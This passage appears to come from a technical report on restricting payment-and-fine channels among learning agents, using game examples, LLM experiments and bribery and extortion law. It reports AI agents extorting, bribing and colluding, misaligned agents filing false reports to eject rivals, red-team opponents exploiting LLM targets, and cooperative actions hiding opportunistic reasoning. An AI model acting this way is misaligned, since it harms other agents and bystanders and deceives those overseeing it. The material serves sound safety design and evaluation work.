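2. Freeze each trained giver and script the recipient to refuse at random moments. Compare the harm it suffers over the next few rounds with the harm after it complies. In the example the difference is 4, which is more than the 2 that B loses by cleaning, so the threat is strong enough to work.
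3. Repeat these refusals at several points in training. If the recipient has not refused for a long time, the giver's response may have drifted, and a late test could miss the threat that taught the recipient to obey.
4. Count the strikes that cost the striker more than they directly bring it.
5. Play the giver against many different scripted opponents and plot the two scores. If the points fall on a line, the giver may be enforcing a fixed split, as Press and Dyson's extorter does.

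If the restriction will apply to agents that already know each other, the designer should test that case separately. Cahyono found in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) that language models can keep colluding after the incentive that started it is gone.

The number of refusals needed to detect a threat depends on how harsh the punishment is. A strike of 4 can force B to clean only if A punishes more than half of B's refusals. At that rate, the chance that five separate refusals all go unpunished is no more than about 3 percent. With a strike of 40, a threat that A carried out 5 percent of the time would be almost enough to force B to clean, and the designer would need 59 refusals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing A strike at least once.

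The fourth step separates punishment from ordinary competition. In Lupu and Precup's version of Harvest, removing a neighbor from play left more apples for the agent that did it, so a strike could benefit the striker directly. By contrast, A loses 1 by striking B and gains only if B behaves differently afterwards. To estimate a strike's direct effect, the designer can replay the episode without the strike while keeping B's later actions the same. Some strikes that reduce the striker's own reward are still justified, for instance when they stop an agent from dumping waste, so the designer needs the list of entitlements to interpret the count.

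### Disabling or pricing harmful actions

The most direct response is to remove the strike from the game, as Yang and colleagues did in Cleanup. A then has to pay B if it wants a clean river. But an action that agents can use to coerce may also be useful in other ways. When Lupu and Precup disabled the beams in Harvest, every group overharvested. A designer also cannot disable every harmful action, because Press and Dyson's extorter needs only the two moves that make up the prisoner's dilemma.

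Penalizing A for each strike leaves the action available, but the penalty has to be very large. With a discount factor of 0.9, a strike that makes B obey from then on is worth 45 to A, so only a penalty above 44 would make it unprofitable. If B already obeys, A has no need to strike and never incurs the penalty.

Transferring the charge to B works much better. If A must give B 2.1 for every strike, B gets −1.9 by refusing and −2 by cleaning, so it refuses. A then loses 3.1 with each strike and gains nothing. The amount transferred has to be between 2 and 4. Below that range B still obeys, and above it B gains by provoking A. However, someone has to identify each strike and estimate the harm it did, which is easy for a beam in a game but hard for an act such as spreading a rumor.

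### Training recipients not to yield

A designer who controls B can instead train it to refuse. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identified what they call unbending strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against an unbending player, an extorter earns less the more it demands, so its best choice is an equal split. In one example, Y plays a generous zero-determinant strategy, which makes Y fall short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by twice as much as X does. With Press and Dyson's payoffs, the scores are:

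| X's extortion factor | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an equal split) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

At a factor of 3, Y scores about 0.5 less than under full cooperation, and X scores about 1.5 less. An X that adjusts its factor to raise its own score will therefore move it towards 1. Chen and Fu found that Y can keep learning and still have this effect, as long as it remains partly unbending.

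The objection is that X may not adjust. Press and Dyson note that resistance is pointless if X has fixed its strategy and stopped watching. In the cleaning example, refusing leaves B 2 worse off per round than cleaning while A keeps striking, and 2 better off per round once A gives up. Leaving discounting aside, B gains overall only if the rounds after A gives up outnumber the rounds in which B refused and A struck. Like a ban on paying ransoms, refusal may also protect others by making threats less rewarding.

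Experiments with people have had mixed results. Chen and Fu cite studies in which people refused to cooperate fully with extortionate computer programs, which left both sides with lower payoffs. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, however, people who knew they were playing a computer in a long game ended up cooperating about as much with an extortionate program as with a generous one. More than half of the extortionate players earned a higher average payoff than they would have from mutual cooperation. People seem more likely to give in when they believe the other side will not change its strategy, and an agent frozen after training does not change its strategy.

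### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal redirects threats towards something harmless. B's designer could make B care exactly as much about A destroying 1 unit of A's own reward as about a strike. A loses as much reward by destroying that unit as by striking, so A can make that threat instead, and B is just as likely to give in. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B loses nothing.

Suppose B refuses a fifth of the time and A always follows through. With strikes, B's average loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 a round. With the surrogate threat it is 1.6, all from the rounds in which B gives in and cleans. A surrogate goal limits the damage when bargaining fails, but it does not reduce this remaining loss or stop extortion.

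In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The aim was for the model to give in to both threats equally often.

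The team compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning on examples in which the model answers surrogate threats as it would ordinary ones
- three separate prompts, which detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and then answer that
- the same three prompts, with a model fine-tuned for the translation

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-prompt method close behind. The single prompt did much worse. The team also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check that the models had not started protecting money in general. The three-prompt method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percent. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 percent, and the single prompt changed them by more than 10 percent when the model could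 not reason first. The three-prompt method also had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so it looks like the best of the four overall.

These tests used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the threats came from written scenarios. They show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a real opponent would choose the harmless one. A has to believe that B cares about the surrogate, and even then A has no reason to threaten it instead, because both threats are equally hard for A to carry out and work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making B slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, which would give A a reason to switch. But if A doesn't notice the surrogate goal, B will give in to ordinary threats less often and suffer for it.

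Surrogate threats are also harder to define when more agents are involved. A strike on B might draw in C, while A destroying its own reward would not, so C might respond to the two threats differently. B may also have choices besides giving in and refusing. For example, it could avoid a strike by moving out of A's reach, but that would not stop A from destroying its own reward. The designer would then have to decide how B should respond to the surrogate threat, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave that problem open.

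## What bribery and extortion law restricts, and with what results

When one way of applying pressure becomes too risky, people look for another, as learning agents do. Legislators have tried many of the restrictions that a channel designer might consider. Their laws differ on whom to punish, how to treat small payments, whether a threat excuses the person who pays, and when it is a crime to demand money by threatening to do something lawful.

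### What each offense forbids

The UK's *Bribery Act 2010* makes it an offense to offer, promise or give someone an advantage to induce or reward the improper performance of a function. It also makes it an offense to request, agree to receive or accept such an advantage. The functions include public duties, business activities and paid work, but only where others expect the person performing them to act in good faith or impartially, or where that person holds a position of trust. Performance is improper when it breaks that expectation. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

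The Act defines bribery more narrowly than the definition used for channels. Suppose A and B were people, and A paid B to dump waste on C's field. The payment would probably be bribery under the Act if B's job was to keep waste off the field. It probably would not be if B was a contractor who owed C nothing, although the dumping might break other laws.

UK bribery law judges conduct by what a reasonable person in the UK would expect. When UK law does not govern the work, courts must ignore local custom unless the local written law allows it. A peer-incentive channel needs a similar rule that disregards custom among the agents, because bribery can spread by example, as it did in Baltaji and Varshney's Luna groups.

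The US splits foreign bribery between two laws. One, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), applies only to those who pay. According to the Department of Justice's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, the law forbids offering or giving anything of value to a foreign official, with corrupt intent, to win or keep business. The bribe does not have to succeed. A court convicted a broker who gave a middleman $500,000 to pass to an official, even though the middleman did not know the official and kept the money.

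Under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act (FEPA), a foreign official who corruptly demands or accepts a bribe in connection with business faces up to 15 years in prison. Congress passed the act in December 2023 and replaced it the following July with a corrected version, the *Foreign Extortion Prevention Technical Corrections Act* (2024). Transparency International U.S. had argued in *The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act Memo* (2023) that punishing only payers left law-abiding companies vulnerable to officials' demands.

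The Hobbs Act of 1946 is the main federal extortion law in the US. It defines extortion as obtaining property from someone with their consent, either through the wrongful use of force, violence or fear, or "under color of official right". In *Evans v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an official can commit the second kind without demanding anything. It is enough to accept a payment knowing that it was made in return for an official act, so the same conduct can be both bribery and extortion.

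The Hobbs Act's property requirement leaves out some coercion. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), an investor threatened to reveal a government lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended an investment. The Supreme Court held that this was not extortion under the Act because a recommendation is not property that one person can obtain from another. A channel rule that covered only payments from victims would leave out the same kind of coercion, since A can use a threat to make B clean without B paying anything.

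The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, covers such cases with a separate offense of criminal coercion. A person commits it by using certain threats to try to restrict someone's freedom of action unlawfully, including threats to commit a crime, accuse someone of a crime, expose a damaging secret or misuse official power.

In England and Wales, the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made to gain something or cause a loss. The demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to back it up. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

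### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The US changed how it enforces the FCPA without changing the law. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day pause on new cases, subject to exceptions, and a review of existing ones. In June, the Department of Justice issued its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). They directed prosecutors to prioritize bribery that involves cartels, harms identifiable US companies or threatens national security, and to look for strong signs of corrupt intent. They also directed prosecutors not to focus on routine business practices or inexpensive courtesies.

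Nicodemus, writing in Compliance Week, reported that the department closed half of its existing foreign-bribery cases during the review. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted at least four corporate agreements that ended early. But prosecutions continued. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) lists two corporate settlements, one corporate indictment and two trial victories in the second half of 2025. An article in Just Security found that there were still far fewer convictions and fines than in the previous ten years. Two former executives pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

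These figures show that a legal ban can become much weaker while its wording stays the same. They measure enforcement, so they don't show whether companies paid more bribes during the pause. A ban built into a channel's code doesn't depend on prosecutors, but whoever controls the code can still change it.

### Punishing the giver, the taker or both

When paying and taking a bribe are both crimes, neither side can report the bribe without admitting to an offense. In 2011, Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser at India's finance ministry, proposed a solution for what he called harassment bribes, which officials demand for something the payer is already entitled to, such as a tax refund. He suggested making it legal to pay these bribes, increasing the penalty for taking them, and returning the money to the payer if a court convicts the official. Payers would then have a reason to report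 officials, and officials who expected this would be less likely to ask for bribes.

The same problem can arise with escrow. Suppose B has already cleaned the river for a payment of 2.5, held in escrow, and the evaluator demands a bribe of 1 to approve the work. B does better to pay 1 and collect 2.5 than to get nothing. If the channel fines both sides 3 for the bribe, B won't report it, because it would lose 3 to recover 1. If B is immune from the fine and gets its 1 back, it gains by reporting, and the evaluator loses by making the demand.

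Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues tested Basu's idea in *Letting the briber go free* (2014). Some participants in their experiment could demand bribes for services that others were entitled to receive. They compared holding both sides liable with holding only the taker liable. Exempting the payer could reduce bribery substantially, but it worked less well when payers had little to gain by reporting or when takers could retaliate.

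Both limits show up in the escrow example. Without the refund, B gains nothing by reporting, so even a small cost would keep it silent. With the refund, suppose the same evaluator will judge B's next job and might wrongly reject it in revenge, which would lose B another 2.5. If the chance of this is $r$, B gains by reporting only when

$$1 > 2.5\,r$$

or when $r$ is below 40 percent. A channel can reduce this risk by assigning each worker a different evaluator after a complaint.

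Critics of Basu's proposal, including the economist Jean Drèze, objected that legalizing these payments could make them seem acceptable and so more common. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo, in *Legalizing Bribe Giving* (2015), considered a version that gives immunity only to payers who report. In 2018, India adopted a similar rule that protects people who were forced to pay if they report it within seven days. Such immunity does not have to make the bribe lawful. As the Department of Justice explains, the court in *United States v. Kozeny* held that Azerbaijan did not legalize bribes by excusing people who voluntarily disclosed them.

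Immunity could do harm if it also covered bribes for wrongdoing. Suppose A pays B 1.25 to dump waste, then reports B and gets the money back. A keeps its gain of 5, and C still loses 6. B might foresee this and refuse, but the channel's design shouldn't depend on B refusing. Only agents that paid for something they were already owed should get immunity.

In practice, the two kinds of bribe can be hard to tell apart. The first FEPA case, which the US announced in November 2026, concerns a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta. Prosecutors allege that the consul took more than $375,000 for access to appointments (Manins, 2026). WSB-TV's *Former Honduran consul general charged in $375K bribery and money laundering scheme* (2026) reports their allegation that the consul required a transport company to collect cash bribes from Hondurans who needed consular services. This makes the company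 look like a victim of extortion.

But the law firm WilmerHale, in *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026), notes that the company also benefited, according to the indictment. The consul allegedly accepted appointments that the consulate would otherwise have refused and put the company's clients ahead of others. On this account, the company was buying favors at the expense of others in the queue.

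Prosecutors had not publicly charged the company by late November. WilmerHale suggests three possible reasons: charges may still come, the company may have cooperated, or its payments may fall under the FCPA's exception for payments that speed up routine work. FEPA has no such exception, so US law can allow a company to pay an official for routine work but forbid the official to take the money. For these payments, the two laws have much the same effect as Basu's proposal, though without the refund.

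### Small payments and routine work

Neither the FCPA nor the Bribery Act sets a minimum value for a bribe. The explanatory notes to the *Bribery Act 2010* leave courts to decide what "advantage" means, using common sense. The Department of Justice says it is hard to imagine a cup of coffee or a taxi fare showing corrupt intent, and that it has never investigated anyone over such a gift.

A fixed threshold would be easy for a channel to apply but also easy to avoid. In one FCPA case, three companies authorized at least 378 payments to Nigerian customs officials, totaling about $2.1 million. The payments averaged about $5,600, so a limit of $10,000 per payment could have missed most of them.

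The FCPA's exception for facilitating payments instead depends on what the money is for. It covers payments for routine acts over which the official has no discretion, such as processing papers or connecting a power supply. The Department of Justice gives the example of a mining company that wants to build a road. The company's agent pays a clerk a small sum to file its permit applications promptly, because the agent has had to wait three months without such payments. The clerk has to file them anyway, so the payment falls under the exception. The agent then makes a modest payment to a director, who approves a route through a protected wetland that saves the company $1 million and six months. This payment is a bribe, because the company should not have received the permit.

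The exception for small payments that speed up work already owed has two weaknesses. If a clerk can process only a certain number of applications a day, moving one forward delays another. And a clerk who earns money by working faster for those who pay has a reason to slow down for everyone else. An agent allowed to take such payments would have the same reason to withhold its work. The Bribery Act has no such exception, and a channel is probably better without one too. If speed is valuable, the channel can sell priority openly and divide the proceeds among those who have to wait.

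### Paying under duress

US law excuses a company that pays an official because of an imminent threat of physical harm. Congress gave the example of paying to stop someone from dynamiting an oil rig. But an official's demand for money in exchange for a contract or entry to a market is no defense. The court in *Kozeny* reasoned that a payer in that position "could have turned his back and walked away".

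This distinction partly matches the refusal test for channels. A company that refuses to pay for a contract loses an opportunity but stays at its baseline, so $R_j$ is 0. A company that refuses to pay to save its oil rig ends up far below its baseline. The two tests differ when an official threatens to close a company's existing business, because refusing would leave the company below its baseline even though nobody is in physical danger. Since most harm in a learning environment is a loss of reward, a channel should use the baseline to decide which payments to excuse.

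Excusing victims who pay is fair, but it leaves the threat profitable. A ban on ransom payments is instead meant to protect future victims by restricting current ones.

In the cleaning example, suppose A threatens to strike B unless B cleans, and always carries out the threat. If B gives in with probability $y$, A expects to gain

$$5y - (1-y)$$

which is positive whenever $y$ is above 1/6. Suppose a rule against giving in reduces $y$ from 1 to 1/2. A still gains 2 a round by making threats, while B's average loss rises from 2 to 3, because B now suffers a strike half the time. The rule helps B only if it is strict enough to make A stop. A ban that victims often break can therefore be worse than none.

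#### Kidnapping and ransomware

Italy banned ransom payments in 1991, after criminal groups had kidnapped hundreds of people for money over two decades. Law 82 required the authorities to freeze the assets of the victim and close relatives, and banned insurance against ransom demands. Prosecutors could still allow a controlled payment as part of an investigation.

Kidnappings became much rarer in the 1990s, but this is weak evidence that the ban worked. They had been falling since the late 1970s, and police action against organized crime probably contributed. The ban also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police while they raised the ransom, so reported cases could have fallen by more than actual ones.

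There is better evidence that paying encourages kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler, in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), compared groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. This supports the argument for refusing to pay but does not show that a legal ban makes families refuse.

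The UK has proposed a narrower ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. Ransomware locks an organization's data until the organization pays. Under the plan, which the Home Office put out for consultation in early 2025, other victims would have to tell the government before paying, and the government could block some payments. In July 2025, the government said it would go ahead with the ban, which nearly three-quarters of respondents had supported.

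North Carolina and Florida already forbid public bodies to pay ransomware attackers, but there is little good evidence on whether the bans have reduced attacks. Attackers might switch to private companies, a form of channel substitution. They might also keep attacking public bodies if they cannot easily tell whether a ban covers their target, or if they can sell the stolen data. A hospital that cannot pay may have to work without its records for weeks. A channel operator who blocks ransom payments should therefore have another way to help victims, such as compensating agents that suffer for refusing.

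### When two lawful acts make a crime

Revealing a true secret about someone is usually legal, and so is asking that person for money. But asking for money in return for keeping the secret is blackmail. Legal scholars have argued for decades about why combining the two should be a crime.

Suppose A sees B dump waste on C's field and demands 1 from B to keep quiet. The main explanations of the puzzle give different reasons for objecting:

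- James Lindgren argued in 1984 that blackmailers bargain with leverage that belongs to someone else. C is the one with a claim against B, but A collects the money.
- Ronald Coase and other economists stressed waste. If silence is worth money, people will spend effort digging up secrets only to bury them again.
- Robert Nozick called blackmail an unproductive exchange, because the victim would be just as well off if the blackmailer did not exist.
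- Mitchell Berman argued in 1998 that the demand is evidence of a bad motive. Someone who would stay silent for money is probably not threatening to speak out of concern for C.

Some libertarians, notably Walter Block, argue that blackmail should be legal because it lets the victim buy silence from someone who might otherwise reveal the secret. But the victim benefits only if the blackmailer would have revealed it without the chance of payment. If the blackmailer would otherwise have kept quiet, the demand leaves the victim worse off.

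Banning every combination of a lawful threat and a lawful demand would go much too far, because it would stop a worker from threatening to leave unless the employer raised their pay. The Model Penal Code's offense of theft by extortion helps separate such cases, because it includes obtaining property by threatening harm "which would not benefit the actor". A worker may benefit from leaving for a better job, but A gets nothing directly from striking B.

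A channel can use the same test for payments that reward restraint. In Harvest, an agent benefits from picking an apple, so the channel would let another agent pay it to leave the apple on the tree. A loses 1 by striking B, so the channel would block B from paying A 1.9 for a promise not to strike. To apply the test, the designer has to estimate the direct benefit of each act, excluding anything the agent gains because others give in.

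The test can miss threats that are profitable to carry out, such as a threat to reveal a secret that a newspaper would pay A 3 for. Nozick accepted that a writer could charge someone for leaving information out of a book, but no more than the income the writer gave up. A channel could similarly cap payments for restraint at the benefit the agent forgoes. However, agents would then gain nothing from honest restraint, so the cap makes sense only for acts that agents often use as threats.

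Second, the Code provides a defense to criminal coercion if the demand is reasonably related to the subject of the threat. For example, A may threaten to report B's dumping to make B stop or repair the damage, but not to make B clean the river for free. A channel could apply this rule by letting agents threaten to report a harm only when their demand would reduce or repair that harm.

### How fighting bribery can encourage extortion

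*Bribery versus extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2010) analyzes a supervisor who reports on an agent's behavior. The supervisor can take a bribe to hide bad behavior, or extort money by threatening to misreport good behavior. Rewarding the supervisor for reporting bad behavior makes bribes less attractive but also makes false reports more profitable.

For example, suppose B gains 1.5 from dumping, a channel charges B 4 for it, and an inspector reports what B does. Without a reward for reporting, an inspector who catches B might accept 2 to stay silent. The inspector cannot extort money from an innocent B, because forging evidence would cost it 1 and bring it nothing.

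The designer now pays the inspector 4 for every report of dumping to stop the bribes. B would never pay more than 4 to avoid the charge, so bribes stop. But the inspector can now make 3 by forging a report, so the threat to forge one is credible. An innocent B has to pay the inspector at least 3 to prevent the forgery.

| | B loses to the inspector or the charge if it dumps | B loses if it does not dump | B's best choice |
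|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, bribery possible | 2 | 0 | Not dump |
| Reward of 4, extortion possible | 4 | 3 to 4 | Dump |

With bribery, the payment of 2 still works as a penalty and outweighs the 1.5 that B gains from dumping. With extortion, behaving well saves B at most 1, so it dumps. Khalil and colleagues likewise find in their model that it can be best to tolerate some bribery, but never extortion, because extortion penalizes agents that have done the right thing.

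The designer does not always have to choose between the two. If the inspector also expects to lose more than 3 for a false report, he gains nothing by forging one. The designer can then keep the reward of 4, as long as somebody else checks enough of the reports.

### Turning legal rules into channel rules

The table translates the main legal rules into rules for a channel.

| Legal rule | Channel rule | Main problem |
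|---|---|---|
| Giver and taker both liable | Penalize both for a payment that causes harm | Neither wants to report it |
| Taker alone liable for harassment bribes | Refund and protect an agent that reports a demand for money to do work already owed | Retaliation and false reports |
| Exception for facilitating payments | Allow small payments for routine work | Agents may withhold work until someone pays |
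| Excuse for duress | Do not penalize an agent for paying if refusal would leave it below its baseline | The threat stays profitable |
| Ransom ban | Block the payment even if the victim wants to make it | Victims suffer until the threats stop |
| Blackmail law | Block payments for holding back from an act that has no direct benefit to the agent | The designer must estimate the benefit |
| Company liable for failing to prevent bribery | Hold an owner responsible for its agents' bribes unless it tested them properly | Owners may do only the minimum testing |

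The last row comes from another part of the *Bribery Act 2010*. A company commits an offense if someone who works for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Applied to a channel, this rule gives owners a reason to check an agent for bribery before they deploy it. This is useful because an owner can usually inspect its own agent more closely than the channel operator can.

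### Where the analogy fails

The law mostly acts after a bribe or threat, so it depends on detection. If the authorities detect a bribe with probability $d$ and impose a penalty $F$, it deters A when

$$dF > g$$

where $g$ is what A gains compared with its best lawful option. In the cleaning example, A keeps about 1 more by paying for dumping than by paying for cleaning. If the authorities detect one bribe in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10. A channel can instead refuse the payment, which works without any penalty and even when A has nothing left to lose.

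Penalties also work only if people change their behavior to avoid them. A policy that is still training will do so if the penalty is part of its reward. A policy frozen before deployment will keep offering bribes however often the channel fines it, so only its owner can respond to the fines.

A court can judge an act that nobody anticipated, because legislators can use words such as "corruptly" and "improperly" and leave judges and juries to apply them to the facts. In the mining example, the same agent makes modest payments to the clerk and the director, but the payments differ because the director had discretion and misused it. A channel can make that distinction only if the designer has already recorded which acts are discretionary and what each applicant is owed. If the designer omits something, the channel will allow a bribe or block an honest payment every time the case comes up.

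Another difference is intent, which courts have to infer from messages, concealment and the way money moved. In one October 2026 case that Morrison Foerster describes, the defendant was part of an alleged scheme that sent more than $14 million in over 70 payments from one consulting company to another owned by an official's wife. The FCPA also covers payers who deliberately avoid learning where their money goes.

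It is unclear what intent would mean for a network that has learned to reward dumping because dumping raised its own reward. But a designer using LIO can get evidence that courts lack, by giving the incentive function thousands of hypothetical observations and seeing what reward it would offer for each act, including acts the recipient has never taken. The designer still has to check these results against actual play, because a learned incentive function can drift, as it did in Yang and colleagues' Cleanup experiment.

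Bribery law also covers favors, gifts to relatives and payments through third parties, whereas a channel can block only what passes through it. If the agents' owners can pay each other outside the system, they can arrange the same bribe there, and only the law can punish it.

A designer can combine the two approaches by blocking payments that clearly pay for harm and holding uncertain ones in escrow until the effects on bystanders are known. This gives the operator some of a court's ability to judge an act by its results, while it can still return the money. But escrow also delays honest payments, and returning A's money does not undo the damage to C's field.

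## Testing a complete set of restrictions

A designer who combines several of these rules has to test them together, because the effect of one rule can depend on the others. In the cleaning example, a cap of 1.5 changes nothing if A may pay for dumping, but it prevents all cooperation if A may not. The following plan extends the earlier procedure for measuring coercion to a whole set of rules.

1. List the abuses to prevent and set a limit for each. In the cleaning example, the designer might require that B never ends below 0, that no payment harms C, and that A does not replace fines with strikes.
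2. Train the agents with no channel, to get a baseline for each of them.
3. Train them with an open channel that allows any payment or fine. If nobody extorts or bribes anyone here, good behavior under a restricted channel is weak evidence that the restrictions work.
4. Train them with each restriction alone, with the complete set, and with the complete set minus one restriction at a time. With six restrictions, this brings the plan to 15 conditions, while testing every combination would take 65.
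5. Add a giver that trains only to exploit the others.
6. Replace some agents with partners the rest have never met.
7. Report the results for each recipient and each group of bystanders.

### Training a giver to exploit

Agents can look safe until an opponent sets out to exploit them. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched for instructions that would make a language-model opponent earn as much as possible from a fixed target. Without telling the opponent which tricks to try, they generated variants of its instructions, played each against the target, kept the most profitable ones and repeated the process.

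In one of the games, two players split 100 and each had a private cost of 30, so an even split left each with 20. Opponents averaged 20 to 22 before the search. Afterwards, they averaged 39 against GPT-5.2 and 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, and the GPT-OSS-120B result showed no measurable variation across 20 episodes. An opponent that earns 65 has taken 95 of the 100, so the target lost 25. The target could have refused that deal at no cost, so a right to refuse gives an agent little protection if an opponent can persuade it not to use that right.

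The exploiting giver should be able to use everything the channel offers, including any procedure for reporting abuse. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language models report each other for breaking rules, and removed any agent that another agent reported. Half the agents ran on a model fine-tuned on unrelated bad examples, such as insecure code. In two of the three environments, these agents filed so many false reports against competitors that good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Keeping a reliability score for each agent, with growing penalties for repeated false reports, worked better. The best such system removed half as many good agents while catching the same share of bad ones.

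Even if the giver finds no way to exploit the others, a better giver might. For this reason, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on an AI player for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, treats the winnings of a trained opponent as a lower bound on how exploitable the player is. A trained exploiter may also give up too easily. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), where agents compete for a shared resource, resistance could deter a trained exploiter, but a scripted one that always claimed the resource took more when contention was high. A designer should therefore test with both kinds. In the cleaning example, this means including a scripted A that never stops striking, because a trained A may stop once B holds out.

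The no-channel comparison should include the same exploiter. Ng and Shen define robustness this way, comparing honest agents' combined earnings under the strongest attack with their combined earnings under the same attack without the mechanism. Because it combines earnings, their definition could miss losses to a single victim.

### The share of the cooperation gain kept

A designer can summarize how much cooperation a set of restrictions preserves as

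$$\text{share kept} = \frac{W_{\text{restricted}} - W_{\text{none}}}{W_{\text{best}} - W_{\text{none}}}$$

where $W$ is the total payoff of everyone affected, including bystanders. $W_{\text{restricted}}$ is the total with the restricted channel, $W_{\text{none}}$ is the total with no channel, and $W_{\text{best}}$ is the highest total possible. A share of 100 percent means that the restrictions cost nothing, and a negative share means that the agents and bystanders would be better off without the channel. Tewolde and colleagues used a similar scale for average payoffs in *CoopEval*.

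In larger games, the designer has to estimate $W_{\text{best}}$. The usual method, training every agent on the group's total reward, can give an estimate that is far too low. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that this method gave an average return of 970 in their version of Cleanup, while agents that kept more of their own reward reached 1,780. Agents that shared no reward got 0, so a channel with a return of 1,260 would score 130 percent against the lower figure and 71 percent against the higher one. The designer should use the highest total that any method has reached and name the method.

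The share does not show who gains. It should appear beside the change in the worst-off recipient's payoff ($D_j$), the change for bystanders, and the substitution index, which measures how much coercion has moved out of the channel.

### Combining rules in the cleaning example

In the cleaning example, $W_{\text{none}}$ is 0 and $W_{\text{best}}$ is 3. The substitution index below starts from the open channel, where B loses 2 because of A's threat of a fine.

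| Rules in force | B's action | Total | Share kept | B's change | C's change | Substitution index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open channel, A threatens a fine | Clean | 3 | 100% | −2 | 0 | – |
| Positive payments only, cap of 1.5 | Dump | −2 | −67% | Just above 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Same, plus a ban on paying for harm | Idle | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with the cap raised to 3 | Clean | 3 | 100% | At or just above 0 | 0 | 0 |
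| Same, but A can commit to a strike | Clean | 3 | 100% | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Same, plus a veto for B | Clean | 3 | 100% | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The cap of 1.5 already blocks payment for cleaning. Adding the harm ban removes the only act A could still buy, so B idles. A designer who saw the total stop at 0 might blame the ban instead of the cap.

Raising the cap to 3 helps only because the ban is in place. Without the ban, A would still pay for dumping, since that is cheaper, and the total would stay at −2. Adding the ban alone raises the total by 2, and making both changes raises it by 5. A designer who tested the higher cap alone would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the cap didn't matter.

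Once A can commit to a strike, it can force B to clean without paying it, so neither the payment rules nor the veto applies. Disabling strikes, or requiring A to compensate B for each one, would restore paid cleaning.

Removing one rule at a time from the complete set (positive payments only, the harm ban, a cap of 3 and no strikes) shows what each contributes. Without the harm ban, B dumps. If A can fine or strike B, B cleans but ends up with −2. The total stays at 3, so the problem is visible only in B's own result. Removing the cap changes nothing, because A never pays much more than 2. The cap is worth keeping only if it guards against something the example leaves out, such as a learned incentive function that drifts.

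### What existing benchmarks can test

The main benchmarks for cooperation do not usually include a channel for both payments and fines, so the designer has to add one. Melting Pot, a suite of small game worlds that includes Cleanup and Harvest, tests whether trained agents still cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but it is slow to run. *SocialJax* rebuilds nine such environments to run on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of a simple game take under 3 hours, compared with about 150 hours or more in Melting Pot on the same hardware. At those speeds, 15 conditions with 20 runs of that length each would take one machine about five weeks in *SocialJax* and five years in Melting Pot.

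One *SocialJax* version of Harvest lets agents zap each other out of an area, so a designer can use it to test whether coercion moves to environment actions. The gift game in *SocialJax* is less useful for testing transfers, because each gift triples the tokens, which creates new value. The designer should also turn off parameter sharing, in which all the agents use one policy network, because an exploiter and its victims need to learn different behavior.

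A 2024 contest used Concordia, a text-based simulator, to test cooperation by language-model agents in settings such as haggling and strikes. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of test with unfamiliar partners. In resident mode, most of the group are copies of the tested agent and a few are strangers. In visitor mode, the tested agent joins a group made up mostly of strangers. For a peer-incentive channel, resident mode can show whether a few exploiters can take advantage of a trained group, and visitor mode can show whether a trained recipient is safe among givers it doesn't know.

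The contest's protocol scores an agent by how many members of the group cooperate, so a worker who cleans under threat would count the same as one who cleans for pay. The contest also used only one small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

Newer benchmarks record more of what happens during play. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores models' actions, reasoning and messages separately across 24 games, and reports that cooperative behavior can accompany opportunistic reasoning. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) logs every bid, offer and counteroffer in a game of auctions and bluffing. Testing a peer-incentive channel requires this kind of record, but the game is competitive, with no obvious gain from cooperation for the restrictions to preserve. The *Inter-Agent Influence* experiments measure coercion more directly than any of these, though their agents apply pressure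 through tools other than a payment channel.

### How many runs are needed

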